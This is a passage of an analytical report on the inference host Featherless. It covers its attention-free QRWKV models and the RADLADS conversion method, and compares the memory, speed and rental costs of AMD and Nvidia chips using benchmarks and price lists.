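An earlier Featherless page, *Qwerky 72B*, advertises a ">1000x improvement in inference costs" for the company's largest attention-free model, now called QRWKV-72B (for "Qwen with RWKV attention"). In a 2025 talk, Cheah put the saving at over 100 times, according to TensorWave's *Slash Inference Costs 100x on AMD GPUs* (2025). When the company's researchers timed a converted model, the largest speed-up they reported was 3.4 times.

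### A cache that grows and a state that doesn't

Besides the key and value that go into the KV cache, a transformer computes a third list of numbers for each token, called a query. To process a new token, it compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far. It then averages the values v, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best:

output = Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ ÷ Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

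Here d is the length of each key. The exponential exaggerates small differences in how well keys match, so the model can pick one token out of thousands. But the server has to keep every key and value, because any of them might be needed later.

Qwen2.5-72B, the Alibaba model from which Featherless made QRWKV-72B, is a typical large transformer. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 80 layers and 8 key-value heads. For each token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number. One token therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes of memory, or 0.33 megabytes. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, the longest Featherless allows on this model, takes up 10.7 gigabytes.

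Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The weight of each token is then just q·kᵢ, and the sum can be rearranged:

Σ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The part in brackets is a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. The server can add each new token to the matrix and then discard its key and value. RWKV refines this idea. In RWKV-6, the version on which QRWKV-72B is based, the matrix S changes with each token as follows:

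Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ diag(wₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The decay w is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. It lets the model keep some kinds of information longer than others.

QRWKV-72B has 64 of these matrices in each of its 80 layers, and each matrix is 128 by 128. That makes 84 million numbers, or 168 megabytes at two bytes each, which is as much as Qwen2.5-72B needs to store 512 tokens. In shorter conversations, QRWKV-72B needs more memory than Qwen2.5-72B. At 32,768 tokens, Qwen2.5-72B needs 64 times as much as QRWKV-72B. The ratio would reach 1,000 at 512,000 tokens, nearly eight times the 65,536-token limit that Featherless sets for QRWKV-72B.

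### What a fixed state forgets

A matrix of fixed size can't store an unlimited amount of text exactly. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that plain linear attention only adds to the matrix, so different memories eventually blur together. Decaying the old values helps, but it fades everything in a column at once.

RWKV-7, the version that Peng and colleagues introduced, can also erase selectively. Before it writes a new value, it looks up what the state already holds for a similar key and removes part of it:

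Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ (diag(wₜ) − κₜ(aₜ⊙κₜ)ᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

The vector κ is the key to erase, and a sets how much to remove from each column. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number.)

The size of the state still limits recall. Peng and colleagues trained small two-layer models to memorise pairs of tokens and tested them on 256 pairs at a time. A model with a state of 8,192 numbers recalled 73 percent of them, and one with 65,536 numbers recalled over 99 percent. Their largest language model, with 2.9 billion parameters, always found a phrase hidden in repetitive text of up to 35,000 tokens, but became unreliable on longer text. This test is easy because repetitive text gives the model little else to remember.

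On short tests, RWKV-7 did well for its size. The 2.9B model matched Qwen2.5-3B's average score in English and beat it in other languages, 61.1 to 55.6, with less than a third of the training data. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 55.0 to Qwen's 65.7.

Three of the 18 people who wrote that paper listed Recursal, Featherless's earlier name, as an affiliation, though none of them was a founder. The company had a more direct role in the method that produced QRWKV-72B.

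### How RADLADS converts a transformer

Training a large RWKV model from scratch would cost millions of dollars. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to reuse a transformer that someone else has already trained. Cheah was one of the paper's four authors, three of whom worked at Recursal.

The method starts by copying the transformer and replacing its attention layers with RWKV layers, which take over the old weights for queries, keys and values where they can. Training then has three steps:

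1. Each new layer learns to produce the same output as the attention layer it replaces. This takes 100 million tokens of text.
2. The whole model learns to give the same probabilities for the next token as the original, the "teacher". This takes 250 to 700 million tokens.
3. The model trains on longer texts, of up to 16,384 tokens, without the teacher. This takes another 100 million tokens.

Goldstein and colleagues say conversion took 350 to 700 million tokens in total, less than 0.005 percent of what the original models needed. They put the cost of converting the 72B model at under $2,000, which is credible. The first two steps took about 61 hours on a server with eight AMD GPUs, and the third took about six more, although at full length it didn't fit on one server. Even with two servers for the last step, the total is under 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at the $2.59 an hour that Featherless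 charges. AMD and TensorWave sponsored the initial computing time.

The $2,000 covers one successful run, not the experiments that led to it. Goldstein and colleagues got much worse results when they skipped the first step or froze the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. This contradicts part of TensorWave's summary of Cheah's talk, which describes those layers as the part Featherless "didn't touch".

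Featherless' blog post *RADLADS* presents the method mainly as a cheap way to test new designs, at up to $20,000 a test instead of $5 million. But a converted model can keep some of the original's behavior, so it may not behave like one trained with the new design from the start. In one of the paper's experiments, Goldstein and colleagues converted another Qwen model to Softpick, a form of attention intended to stop models from focusing on a few meaningless tokens, known as attention sinks. The converted model scored about as well as the original but still had the sinks.

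### How good are the converted models?

QRWKV-72B scores close to its teacher on short multiple-choice tests, and slightly higher on a few. The main exception is MMLU, where it got 22.5 percent of answers wrong, compared with the teacher's 16.6 percent. Goldstein and colleagues found much larger losses on harder tests, which they ran on smaller models.

| Test | Model size | What it measures | Original | Converted |
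|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 72B | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| MMLU | 72B | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 83.4 | 77.5 |
| GSM8K | 7B | School maths problems | 85.9 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval | 7B | Writing short programs | 79.9 | 50.0 |
| Minerva Math | 8B | Harder maths, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens | 59.9 | 27.6 |
| RULER | 7B | Finding and tracking details in 16,384 tokens | 69.7 | 16.5 |

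The Minerva result especially weakens the claim about cost, because linear attention makes long answers cheaper but the converted model gained almost nothing from writing them. When Goldstein and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the original model's score rose by 18.5 points and the converted model's by 1.7.

The good scores on short tests are also weaker evidence than they look. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared converted models with a much simpler way to save memory, which is to let each token in the original transformer see only the first four tokens and the 60 most recent, with no further training. With this restriction, Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.8 on MMLU, against 77.5 for QRWKV-72B. A cache of 64 tokens takes up 21 megabytes, an eighth of the RWKV state. If a model can do well on these tests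 with so little memory, the tests can't show how well RWKV remembers a long text.

The 64-token window fails when the model has to write out its reasoning, scoring close to zero on GSM8K. But a 512-token window on Qwen2.5-32B scored 52.8 on the same test, compared with 44.1 for the RWKV conversion and 75.1 for full attention. On HumanEval at the smallest size, 7B, all three RWKV conversions beat every window that Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues tried on the same original model. A sliding window also doesn't work for long documents, because it discards the keys and values of all tokens outside it.

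### How much memory and time does it save?

To measure speed, Goldstein and colleagues sent 32 requests at once to a 32B transformer and to an RWKV version of the same size, each on one H100. With 8,000 tokens of input and 256 of output, the RWKV model finished 1.6 times as fast. With 6,000 in and 2,000 out, it was 3.4 times as fast.

The set-up favored RWKV. A 32B model stored at two bytes per parameter fills about 64 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, so the GPU probably had room for only a few of the transformer's 32 caches at a time. Featherless serves most models in FP8, which leaves more room for caches.

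Removing attention doesn't make the weights smaller, which limits the saving. QRWKV-72B has 79.3 billion parameters, compared with 72.7 billion for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the increase probably comes from an extra matrix in each layer that controls how much of the RWKV output passes through. The table shows the total memory each model needs, with weights in FP8 and two bytes for each number in the cache or state.

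| Conversations at once | Qwen2.5-72B | QRWKV-72B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 32,768 tokens | 83 GB | 79 GB | 1.05 |
| 30 of 2,000 tokens | 92 GB | 84 GB | 1.1 |
| 30 of 32,768 tokens | 395 GB | 84 GB | 4.7 |

RWKV therefore saves a lot only when many people have long conversations with the same model at the same time. The ratios are also a rough guide to speed, since a GPU has to read the weights and all the caches to produce each token.

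Featherless passes on a saving about as large as the one in the table's last row. Its *Models & Model Compatibility* lists QRWKV-72B at one concurrent unit, the company's measure of capacity, and Qwen2.5-72B at four. The 32B versions take one and two, respectively. The memory saving calculated in the table would reach four to one with about 24 full-length conversations running at once.

QRWKV-72B probably doesn't get that much use. OpenRouter, a site that passes requests to many providers, had too little activity for the model to show a usage chart on its page, *Qrwkv 72B* (2025). This is weak evidence, because OpenRouter is only one way to reach the model. Still, Featherless may have set the low rate partly to promote its own model. Customers who pay by the token don't necessarily benefit from the low rate, because their price depends on the model rather than on units. According to Featherless'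 *Developer and Credits*, some rarely used models cost more than the normal rate for their class.

### Why large models kept some attention

The developers of the largest open models have adopted linear attention in only some of their layers. Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano are hybrids, in which most layers have a fixed-size state and the rest keep full attention. If Qwen2.5-72B kept attention in a quarter of its layers and used RWKV in the others, a 32,768-token conversation would take up 2.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 10.7. Pure RWKV would need only 0.17 gigabytes, but the hybrid could still look up exact details anywhere in the text.

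The best recent conversions are hybrids too. Raje, Nayak and colleagues argue in *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) that methods such as RADLADS do badly on long tasks because the converted model trains only on fixed texts. In use, the model reads its own output, so an early mistake enters the state and affects everything that follows. Goldstein and colleagues had seen a symptom of this when one of their models began repeating itself while reasoning, which they stopped by adding reasoning examples to the training data.

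Raje and colleagues added a stage in which the converted model writes its own text and the original model corrects it token by token. The texts start at 512 tokens and double in length each time progress stalls, up to about 32,000 tokens. They used this method on two 36-layer models, keeping attention in nine layers of each. Both converted models matched the originals at finding details in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the converted Qwen3-4B scored 92 percent and the original scored 96.4 percent.

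This took about 3 billion tokens of training, at least four times as many as RADLADS. The new models also had attention layers, which QRWKV-72B lacks, so the results don't show how much a pure RWKV model would gain from the extra stage. Its recall might improve little. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that converted hybrids depend heavily on their few attention layers to find details in long texts. Fine-tuning them on mathematical reasoning can damage this ability, which matters for a host whose catalogue is mostly fine-tunes.

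The move to hybrids supports the RWKV community's view that most attention layers are unnecessary. The Gated DeltaNet layers that Raje and colleagues used are closely related to RWKV-7 and also erase an old value before writing a new one. But the shift to hybrids gives Featherless little advantage over its competitors, since any host can run Qwen3.5. Pure RWKV models remain small. The version that RWKV released in August 2026 has 7.2 billion parameters, while the largest model in Featherless's catalogue has 2.8 trillion.

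Featherless doesn't give hybrids the same discount either. Qwen3-Next-80B, a hybrid about the same size as QRWKV-72B, takes four units, even though its cache is also much smaller than an ordinary transformer's. The number of units is therefore a poor guide to what a model costs to run.

### How much of the catalogue benefits?

In August 2026, seven of the roughly 205 classes of model on Featherless's list had no attention: four RWKV models, the two QRWKV models and a small model of another design, Mamba. About twenty more were hybrids, including a dozen versions of Qwen3.5. Classes without attention made up about 3 percent of the total, but they probably accounted for a much smaller share of individual models, because most people fine-tune Llama, Qwen or Mistral.

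Featherless could in principle convert the rest. By Goldstein and colleagues' timings, converting a 7B model takes 58 GPU-hours, or about $150 at Featherless's retail rate. Converting 40,000 models of that size would cost about $6 million, nearly a third of the Series A, and larger models would cost more.

The greater problem is that conversion may undo the fine-tuning, which is the reason a customer picks one particular model out of thousands. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that converting a model on general web text can weaken what it learned in later training, such as how to follow instructions, and describes this as a shortcoming of all existing methods for making hybrids. RADLADS also uses general web text.

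Featherless doesn't seem to be going in this direction. In its post about RADLADS, it said that QRWKV2, a successor based on Qwen 3, was "already training" and would lead to linear models as good as OpenAI's best at the time. More than a year later, the only QRWKV models on its list were the two based on Qwen2.5.

Linear attention also does little to cut the cost of serving the unpopular models that set Featherless apart from other hosts. An obscure fine-tune rarely has more than one user at a time, and with one user the weights take up nearly all the memory. It doesn't shorten cold starts either, since QRWKV-72B has more weights to load than the transformer it came from. RWKV has lowered the company's costs mainly indirectly, through the model-swapping system that the team first built for customers' RWKV fine-tunes.

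## What do AMD's chips change?

Featherless credits its low prices mostly to hardware. In *The Together AI alternative for open-model inference*, a page aimed at customers of a larger competitor, the company says it runs models on AMD chips instead of Nvidia ones, and that AMD's cost less for the same amount of work. AMD's chips do offer much cheaper memory, but whether they also produce cheaper tokens depends on the model and the software. For the model Featherless uses as its example, independent tests suggest that Nvidia's chips produce cheaper tokens.

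### Why memory limits inference

A GPU reads all of a model's weights for each token, so its memory bandwidth (how many bytes it can read per second) limits its speed. Of AMD's chips, Featherless promotes the MI325X most. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X*, a specification page from a chip-industry research firm, lists its bandwidth as 6 terabytes a second and its FP8 speed as 2,615 trillion operations a second. The chip takes 12 milliseconds to read Qwen2.5-72B's 73 gigabytes of FP8 weights, but only 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per parameter. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time, and the user gets at most about 80 tokens a second.

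Batching uses up the idle time, and in this example about 220 conversations would keep the arithmetic units busy. But with this model, the KV cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes up 2.6 gigabytes. An MI325X has 256 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and about 70 such conversations, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes, enough for the weights and two conversations.

Arithmetic speed matters more when the model is processing a prompt, because it can handle thousands of tokens at once. A service that mostly summarises long documents therefore gains less from extra memory than one that writes long answers.

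Many new open models are mixtures of experts, which need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for example, has 117 billion parameters, according to MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. It uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, but all of them have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

A model with 120 billion parameters takes up about 120 gigabytes in FP8, so it fits on one MI325X but needs two H100s. But OpenAI released most of GPT-OSS 120B's weights in a four-bit format, so that model takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on a single H100.

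### What the memory costs

Rental prices vary a lot between sellers and from month to month. In the table, the MI325X price is what Featherless charged in December 2026, and the H100 price is the one it chose for comparison. The MI355X (AMD's newer chip) and B200 prices are cloud-provider averages that Signal65 (2026), a hardware-testing firm, collected on 10 July. The B300 price comes from Featherless' *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories*, which puts the rent for four at $23,360 a month, or $8 an hour each.

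| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Price per hour | Per 100 GB | Per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 6 TB/s | $2.59–3.29 | $1.01–1.29 | $0.43–0.55 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | $4.71 | $1.64 | $0.59 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | $3.95 | $4.94 | $1.18 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | $7.80 | $4.33 | $0.98 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | $8.00 | $2.78 | $1.00 |

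The MI325X is the cheapest by either measure. Nvidia's B300 has more memory than the MI325X and as much as the MI355X, so AMD's advantage over Nvidia's newer chips is mainly price.

Part of this advantage, which Featherless calls "structural", comes from the rental market. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning a chip, including power and financing, costs a large cloud company $1.10 an hour for an MI325X, $1.17 for an H100 and $2.26 for a B300. By that measure, the MI325X is only 6 percent cheaper than the H100. The B300 costs about twice as much to own as an MI325X, but three times as much to rent at Featherless's prices. If Nvidia chips became less scarce, their rents could fall a long way before their owners lost money.

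### The rental service of December 2026

In December 2026 Featherless launched a beta service that rents out GPUs by the hour. An instance costs $3.29 an hour and runs until the customer shuts it down. A job costs $2.59 an hour and stops billing when the program ends. Jobs suit work with a definite end, such as fine-tuning a model or processing a batch of documents, while a server that waits for requests needs an instance.

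Featherless claims that the service costs 74 to 80 percent less per gigabyte of memory than an H100 at $3.95 an hour. The sum is right for the 256 gigabytes of an MI325X. But customers rent whole chips, and per chip the saving is only 17 percent for an instance and 34 percent for a job. How much a customer saves in practice depends on how many chips the model needs:

| Model in FP8 | Weights | MI325Xs | H100s | Saving per hour |
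|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 GB | 1 | 1 | 17–34% |
| 120B | 120 GB | 1 | 2 | 58–67% |
| GLM 5.2 (753B) | 753 GB | 4 | 10 | 67–74% |

The savings in the table assume that the customer needs only enough chips to hold the model. For a small model with one user at a time, cost per unit of bandwidth is a better guide, and by that measure the MI325X is 53 to 63 percent cheaper. For a small model with many users and short conversations, the saving per chip is the right starting point, but only if both chips are equally fast. Customers get the full 74 to 80 percent saving if they can fill all 256 gigabytes, for example with long conversations or several models on the same chip.

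The H100 is also easy to beat on memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and 141 gigabytes. *The Real Cost of AI Inference in 2026*, a post on a GPU vendor's blog, lists H200s at $2.30 to $4.54 an hour. Compared with an H200 at $2.60, Featherless's service is 30 to 45 percent cheaper per gigabyte, but its instances cost more per chip. Prices have risen since, at least for the B200, which the same post lists at $4.99 to $6.02 for the first quarter. An H200 at $2.60 may therefore be hard to find now.

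Featherless makes a more misleading comparison on its page about Together AI. It offers a "full managed node" of MI325X chips for $7,500 a month and says this is 4.3 times less than Together's full node, which has eight H100s. Featherless charges almost the same, $7,592, for four MI325Xs, so its "full" node most likely has four chips. Four H100s from Together would be a fairer comparison. They cost 2.1 times as much and have less than a third of the memory.

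### CUDA, ROCm and the work in between

A chip's specifications matter only if software can use them. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building CUDA, the software that lets programs use its GPUs. PyTorch and the other main AI frameworks use CUDA, so code written in Python runs on Nvidia chips by default. Dina (2026), in *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready*, attributes Nvidia's share of about 80 percent of the market for data-centre AI chips to this convenience. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, which is mostly open source. PyTorch also runs on ROCm, so many models work on AMD chips without code changes, though often slowly.

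To run a model fast, engineers need good kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A fast kernel has to suit the chip's caches and the shapes its arithmetic units accept, so a kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips is of little use on AMD's. An inference engine then chooses the right kernels, forms batches and manages the KV caches. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang run on both companies' chips. AMD also has its own engine, ATOM, which is often faster but lacks features that large customers want.

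When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, vLLM could run it on AMD's MI355X the same day. But *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the AMD kernels failed on long conversations with many turns, and that vLLM was unusable for realistic work on that chip for the first week. ROCm also had no function for copying many small pieces of memory at once until version 7.14. This made it slow to move KV caches to main memory, which servers do when GPU memory is full.

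Engineers also have to keep models working after they have made them fast. Hundreds of people contribute to vLLM, and many of them work on Nvidia hardware, so a change can break AMD support without its author noticing. To prevent this, a project can run automatic tests on AMD chips and block any change that fails. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that vLLM added blocking tests for eight major groups of features in June. AMD's engineers were aiming for at least 90 percent of CUDA's test coverage, but were set back in July when managers reassigned their test machines. AMD's development clusters had less than a tenth of the capacity of Nvidia's.

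Even so, SemiAnalysis, which once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips, now gives it "a great chance", provided that AMD finds more test machines and solves its production problems. In the spring, new kernels and fixes in vLLM made Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times as responsive on AMD chips within 30 days.

Featherless's work on GLM 5.2 shows how much effort one model can take. Working with AMD and the model's developer, Z.ai, its engineers wrote new AMD kernels for the model's unusual form of attention and set up a shared cache so that the system doesn't reprocess opening text that requests have in common. They also added speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little computation guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so the chips load the large model's weights less often. Featherless says the result took a year of work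 on AMD's chips.

The company can't do this for all 225 model classes in its catalogue. It says most of the catalogue runs on AMD but "not every model does", and advises customers to ask before moving a particular model. It hasn't published a list of the exceptions. Featherless' December 2026 page *Dedicated GPU inference* advises customers who depend heavily on CUDA to stay on Nvidia, and lists four Nvidia chips and two from AMD.

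AI agents are making this work cheaper. According to Shan and colleagues, Anthropic's head of compute used Claude to get the company's inference software running on AMD chips over a weekend. Infinity, the start-up that Dina describes, sells an agent intended to do the same for any chip within days. If these tools work well, Featherless can support more of its catalogue on AMD, but competitors can also switch to AMD more easily.

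### Featherless's throughput figures

Featherless publishes how many tokens a month it expects from each chip:

| Chip | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI325X | 500 million | 675 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 200 million | 70 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 1 billion | 700 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.5 billion | 1 billion |

*Plans*, a Featherless documentation page, gives the same figures. Neither page specifies the number format, the engine, the prompt length, the number of users or whether input tokens count.

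Even at face value, the figures show a smaller advantage for AMD than the company claims in its sales pitch. GPT-OSS 120B costs about the same to run on either chip. At the hourly prices in the earlier table, a million tokens cost $3.78 on an MI325X at the job rate and $4.80 at the instance rate, compared with $3.89 on a B300. The MI325X is much cheaper for Gemma 4 31B, at $2.80 to $3.56 per million tokens, compared with $5.84 on the B300.

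These can't be the chips' top speeds. Featherless sells output from GPT-OSS 120B for $0.55 per million tokens, so if an MI325X could produce only 500 million a month, the company would lose money on nearly every request. That monthly figure averages 190 tokens a second, and the H100's 200 million averages 76. In Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025), one H200 running GPT-OSS 120B produced 190 tokens a second for one user and 2,668 for 128 users at once. Featherless's own test of GLM 5.2, a far more demanding model, reached about 260 a second per MI325X. The published figures probably allow for idle hours or reflect what Featherless is willing to promise.

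The figures could still be a fair guide to how the chips compare, if the company tested them all under the same conditions. The Gemma figures make this doubtful. An MI325X supposedly produces nearly ten times as many tokens as an H100, although it has only 1.8 times the bandwidth and 3.2 times the memory. Featherless may have run the model in FP16, in which its 62 gigabytes of weights leave an H100 little room for caches. Or it may have used a slower version of the H100. It lists the chip with HBM2e memory, which Nvidia used in the plug-in card version, and that card has a bandwidth of only 2 terabytes a second.

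### Independent tests of the same chips

Featherless says that on its infrastructure, an MI325X sustains about 2.5 times as much GPT-OSS 120B work as an H100. SemiAnalysis found the opposite with InferenceX, an open benchmark that continuously runs models on vLLM, SGLang and the chipmakers' own engines, and publishes the settings. *gpt-oss 120B — H100 vs MI325X* compares the chips using four-bit weights, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The throughput in the table includes input tokens.

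| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | H100, per chip | MI325X, per chip | H100's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8,610 | 4,542 | 1.9 times |
| 72 | 7,306 | 3,543 | 2.1 times |
| 89 | 6,413 | 1,440 | 4.5 times |

The result was similar with shorter prompts of 1,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H100 vs MI325X Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at 8 to 10 cents on the H100 and 22 to 40 cents on the MI325X, based on the cost of owning the chips.

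This test probably understates what the MI325X can do. AMD's older MI300X has the same arithmetic units but less memory and bandwidth, so it shouldn't be faster. But SemiAnalysis measured 63 to 160 percent more throughput on the MI300X than on the MI325X with the same model. The most likely cause is older or less well-tuned software on the MI325X. In SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Chip comparison*, the MI300X reached 80 percent of the H100's throughput at a moderate speed per user and 41 percent at a high speed. An MI325X with equally good software should do at least as well.

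At Featherless's rental prices, an MI325X needs 66 percent of an H100's throughput at the job rate, and 83 percent at the instance rate, to break even with an H100 priced at $3.95. SemiAnalysis measured 22 to 53 percent for the MI325X. At the 80 percent the MI300X reached, the job rate would be a slightly better deal than the H100, and the instance rate slightly worse.

Featherless may still be right about its own servers. After loading GPT-OSS 120B, an H100 has about 15 gigabytes left. A conversation of 32,000 tokens needs 1.2 gigabytes of cache with this model, so the H100 can hold about 12 such conversations at once, while an MI325X can hold 160. SemiAnalysis used shorter conversations and, judging by the number of users it reports, probably ran its H100s in groups of two or four, which share one copy of the weights and have more memory left for conversations. A customer with a single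 GPU and long conversations could therefore see the advantage Featherless describes, but it doesn't hold for the two chips in general.

The company reports testing GLM 5.2 on four MI325Xs and on four B300s by replaying traces of its own agents, with prompts of 2,000 to 220,000 tokens. It found that the B300s did about 11.5 percent more work but cost three times as much. Two sets of four MI325Xs cost 35 percent less than the B300s, matched their speed with two requests at a time, and were faster with four to twelve.

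This is Featherless's best evidence that AMD's chips can save money on a large model, but the company tuned the AMD side for a year and doesn't describe similar work on the B300s, which have a third more bandwidth and much more arithmetic power. A gap of 11.5 percent is surprisingly small for such different chips. One of the published figures is also wrong: with eight requests at once in FP8, Featherless reports 70 tokens a second for each and 896 in total, but eight times 70 is 560. (The total of 896 is eight times the speed of a single request running alone.)

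Featherless is also testing a four-bit version, which raised total throughput with 16 requests from 1,034 to 1,482 tokens a second. The MI325X can't do four-bit arithmetic, so it has to convert the numbers before multiplying them, and the gain comes from reading fewer bytes. The company doesn't yet recommend this version because it hasn't finished checking its accuracy.

### How AMD's newer chip compares

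The MI355X, which Featherless also offers, supports four-bit arithmetic and is far more powerful. SemiAnalysis found that it delivered about four times the throughput per chip of an H100 on GPT-OSS 120B.

In a study commissioned by AMD, *AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform*, Lewis, Fellows and Moccari (2026) found that the MI355X was 1.3 times as fast as the B200 on GPT-OSS 120B, with ATOM running on the AMD chips and TensorRT-LLM on Nvidia's. With vLLM on both, it was 1.27 times as fast on Qwen3-Next-80B but only 86 percent as fast on Kimi K2.6. They also report up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar, but most of that advantage comes from July's rental prices. With SemiAnalysis's ownership costs instead, the advantage falls to 1.5 times on GPT-OSS 120B and disappears on Kimi K2.6.

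MLPerf results also suggest a close race. Chipmakers run these tests themselves under common rules, and other participants review the results. In the April 2026 round, a server with eight MI355Xs produced 102,282 tokens a second on Llama 2 70B, according to Principled Technologies, a testing company. Eight MI325Xs had produced 32,028, but they used FP8, while the newer chips used FP4. StorageReview reports that the MI355X matched the B200 when response speed didn't matter, and reached 92 percent of the B300's throughput.

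*MLPerf Inference v6.1* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that in the September round, Nvidia's GB300, a system built from B300-class chips, led on GPT-OSS 120B, while AMD's platform beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B. AMD led on DeepSeek-R1, but cluster size may explain that result, since AMD used 512 chips and Nvidia's largest entry had 288. The Decoder noted in April that direct comparison is difficult because the companies choose different models and system sizes. Llama 2 70B is also unrepresentative of current work, since it dates from 2023 and can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time.

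Quilici and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of Featherless's agent customers. Their benchmark, AgentX, replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with many turns and up to a million tokens of context. In August 2026, the result for the MI355X depended heavily on the model and the engine:

| Model | Engine on the MI355X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | ATOM | Better value than GB300 for response times of 40 to 60 seconds |
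| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang | Level with B200 on value until Nvidia's software improved on 21 August |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM | Better value than GB300 at some speeds |
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang | Up to 5 times the cost of Nvidia's chips at high speed |
| MiniMax M3 | vLLM | Far behind |
| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang | Nvidia more than 20 times as fast at 90 tokens a second per user |

Memory size helped AMD most with Kimi K3, which is too big for a server of eight B200s. The B200s performed badly when the model was spread over more than one server, until vLLM's developers adapted the software. Elsewhere the software mattered more. With GLM 5.3, switching to a different engine turned a heavy loss into a partial win on the same chip. A host that can tune its own software therefore has a real chance to get more out of AMD's chips than its competitors do, but only on the models it has tuned the software for.

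AMD's next chip, the MI455X, will also need its own tuning. Shan and colleagues found that it uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so it needs different kernels and separate tests. The MI455X will have 432 gigabytes of memory, compared with 288 for Nvidia's Rubin, so AMD will keep its lead in capacity. Their memory bandwidth will be nearly equal, at 23.3 terabytes a second for the MI455X and 22 for Rubin.

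### What cheap memory could do for the catalogue

For the tens of thousands of models that hardly anyone uses, throughput matters much less than the cost of keeping a model ready. An idle model takes up memory but uses no compute or bandwidth. In FP8, an 8B model fills 3 percent of an MI325X's memory, which costs $59 to $75 a month at Featherless's rental rates. The same amount of memory on an H100 rented at $3.95 an hour costs $288 a month. The full saving of 74 to 80 percent per gigabyte therefore applies to these rarely used models.

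The MI325X's extra memory still isn't enough to eliminate cold starts. If all 40,000 models were 20 gigabytes each, keeping them loaded on MI325Xs would cost at least $2.4 million a month, about five times the company's revenue in April 2026. But Featherless could keep more of them loaded: 300 MI325Xs have 77 terabytes of memory, enough for about 3,800 models of that size if nothing else needed the space, while 300 H100s could hold 1,200. To benefit, Featherless would have to keep several models on each chip. The design that pico_creator described in 2024 ran one model per server, and the company hasn't said whether that has changed.

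## How does Featherless charge, and do its prices cover its costs?

For its first two years, Featherless charged customers a fixed monthly fee, however many tokens they used. In the summer of 2026 it moved applications to per-token billing and kept the fixed fee only for people who chat with a model themselves. The company doesn't publish its margins, but its price lists, chip rental prices and one interview about revenue allow a rough estimate. Token prices probably cover the cost of running busy models but not rarely used ones, and the company as a whole was probably losing money in April 2026.

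### Concurrent units and the flat plans

Because Featherless doesn't count tokens, it limits how much each customer can run at once. According to its documentation page *Concurrent Unit Limits*, every plan has a number of concurrent units, and each request reserves some of them until it finishes or the customer cancels it. A request takes one unit if the model has fewer than 16 billion parameters, two if it has fewer than 35 billion, and four if it has 70 billion or more. A customer with four units can run four requests to small models at once, two to larger models, or one to a very large model. If a request would exceed the plan's total, Featherless rejects it with an error code, and the customer's software has to try again.

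The number of units a model takes only loosely reflects its cost. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes four units, the same as a 70-billion-parameter model, although its weights are 40 times as large. Customers on a flat plan therefore had no reason to choose a smaller model once they had paid for four units.

Featherless sold these plans as "flat pricing with unlimited tokens". The $10 plan covered models of up to 15 billion parameters, with two requests at once and conversations of up to 16,000 tokens. The $25 plan covered any model, with four units and conversations of up to 32,000 tokens. The Scale plan, for businesses, started at $75 and could grow to any number of units. A later plan, Max, cost $200 and allowed eight connections and conversations of up to 256,000 tokens.

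Featherless restricted its cheaper plans from the start. In its June 2024 *Terms of Service*, it limited individual plans to interactive use, prototyping and experiments, and threatened to cancel the subscriptions of people who used them for anything else. Scale customers could use the service for any application and resell it.

### The switch to billing by the token

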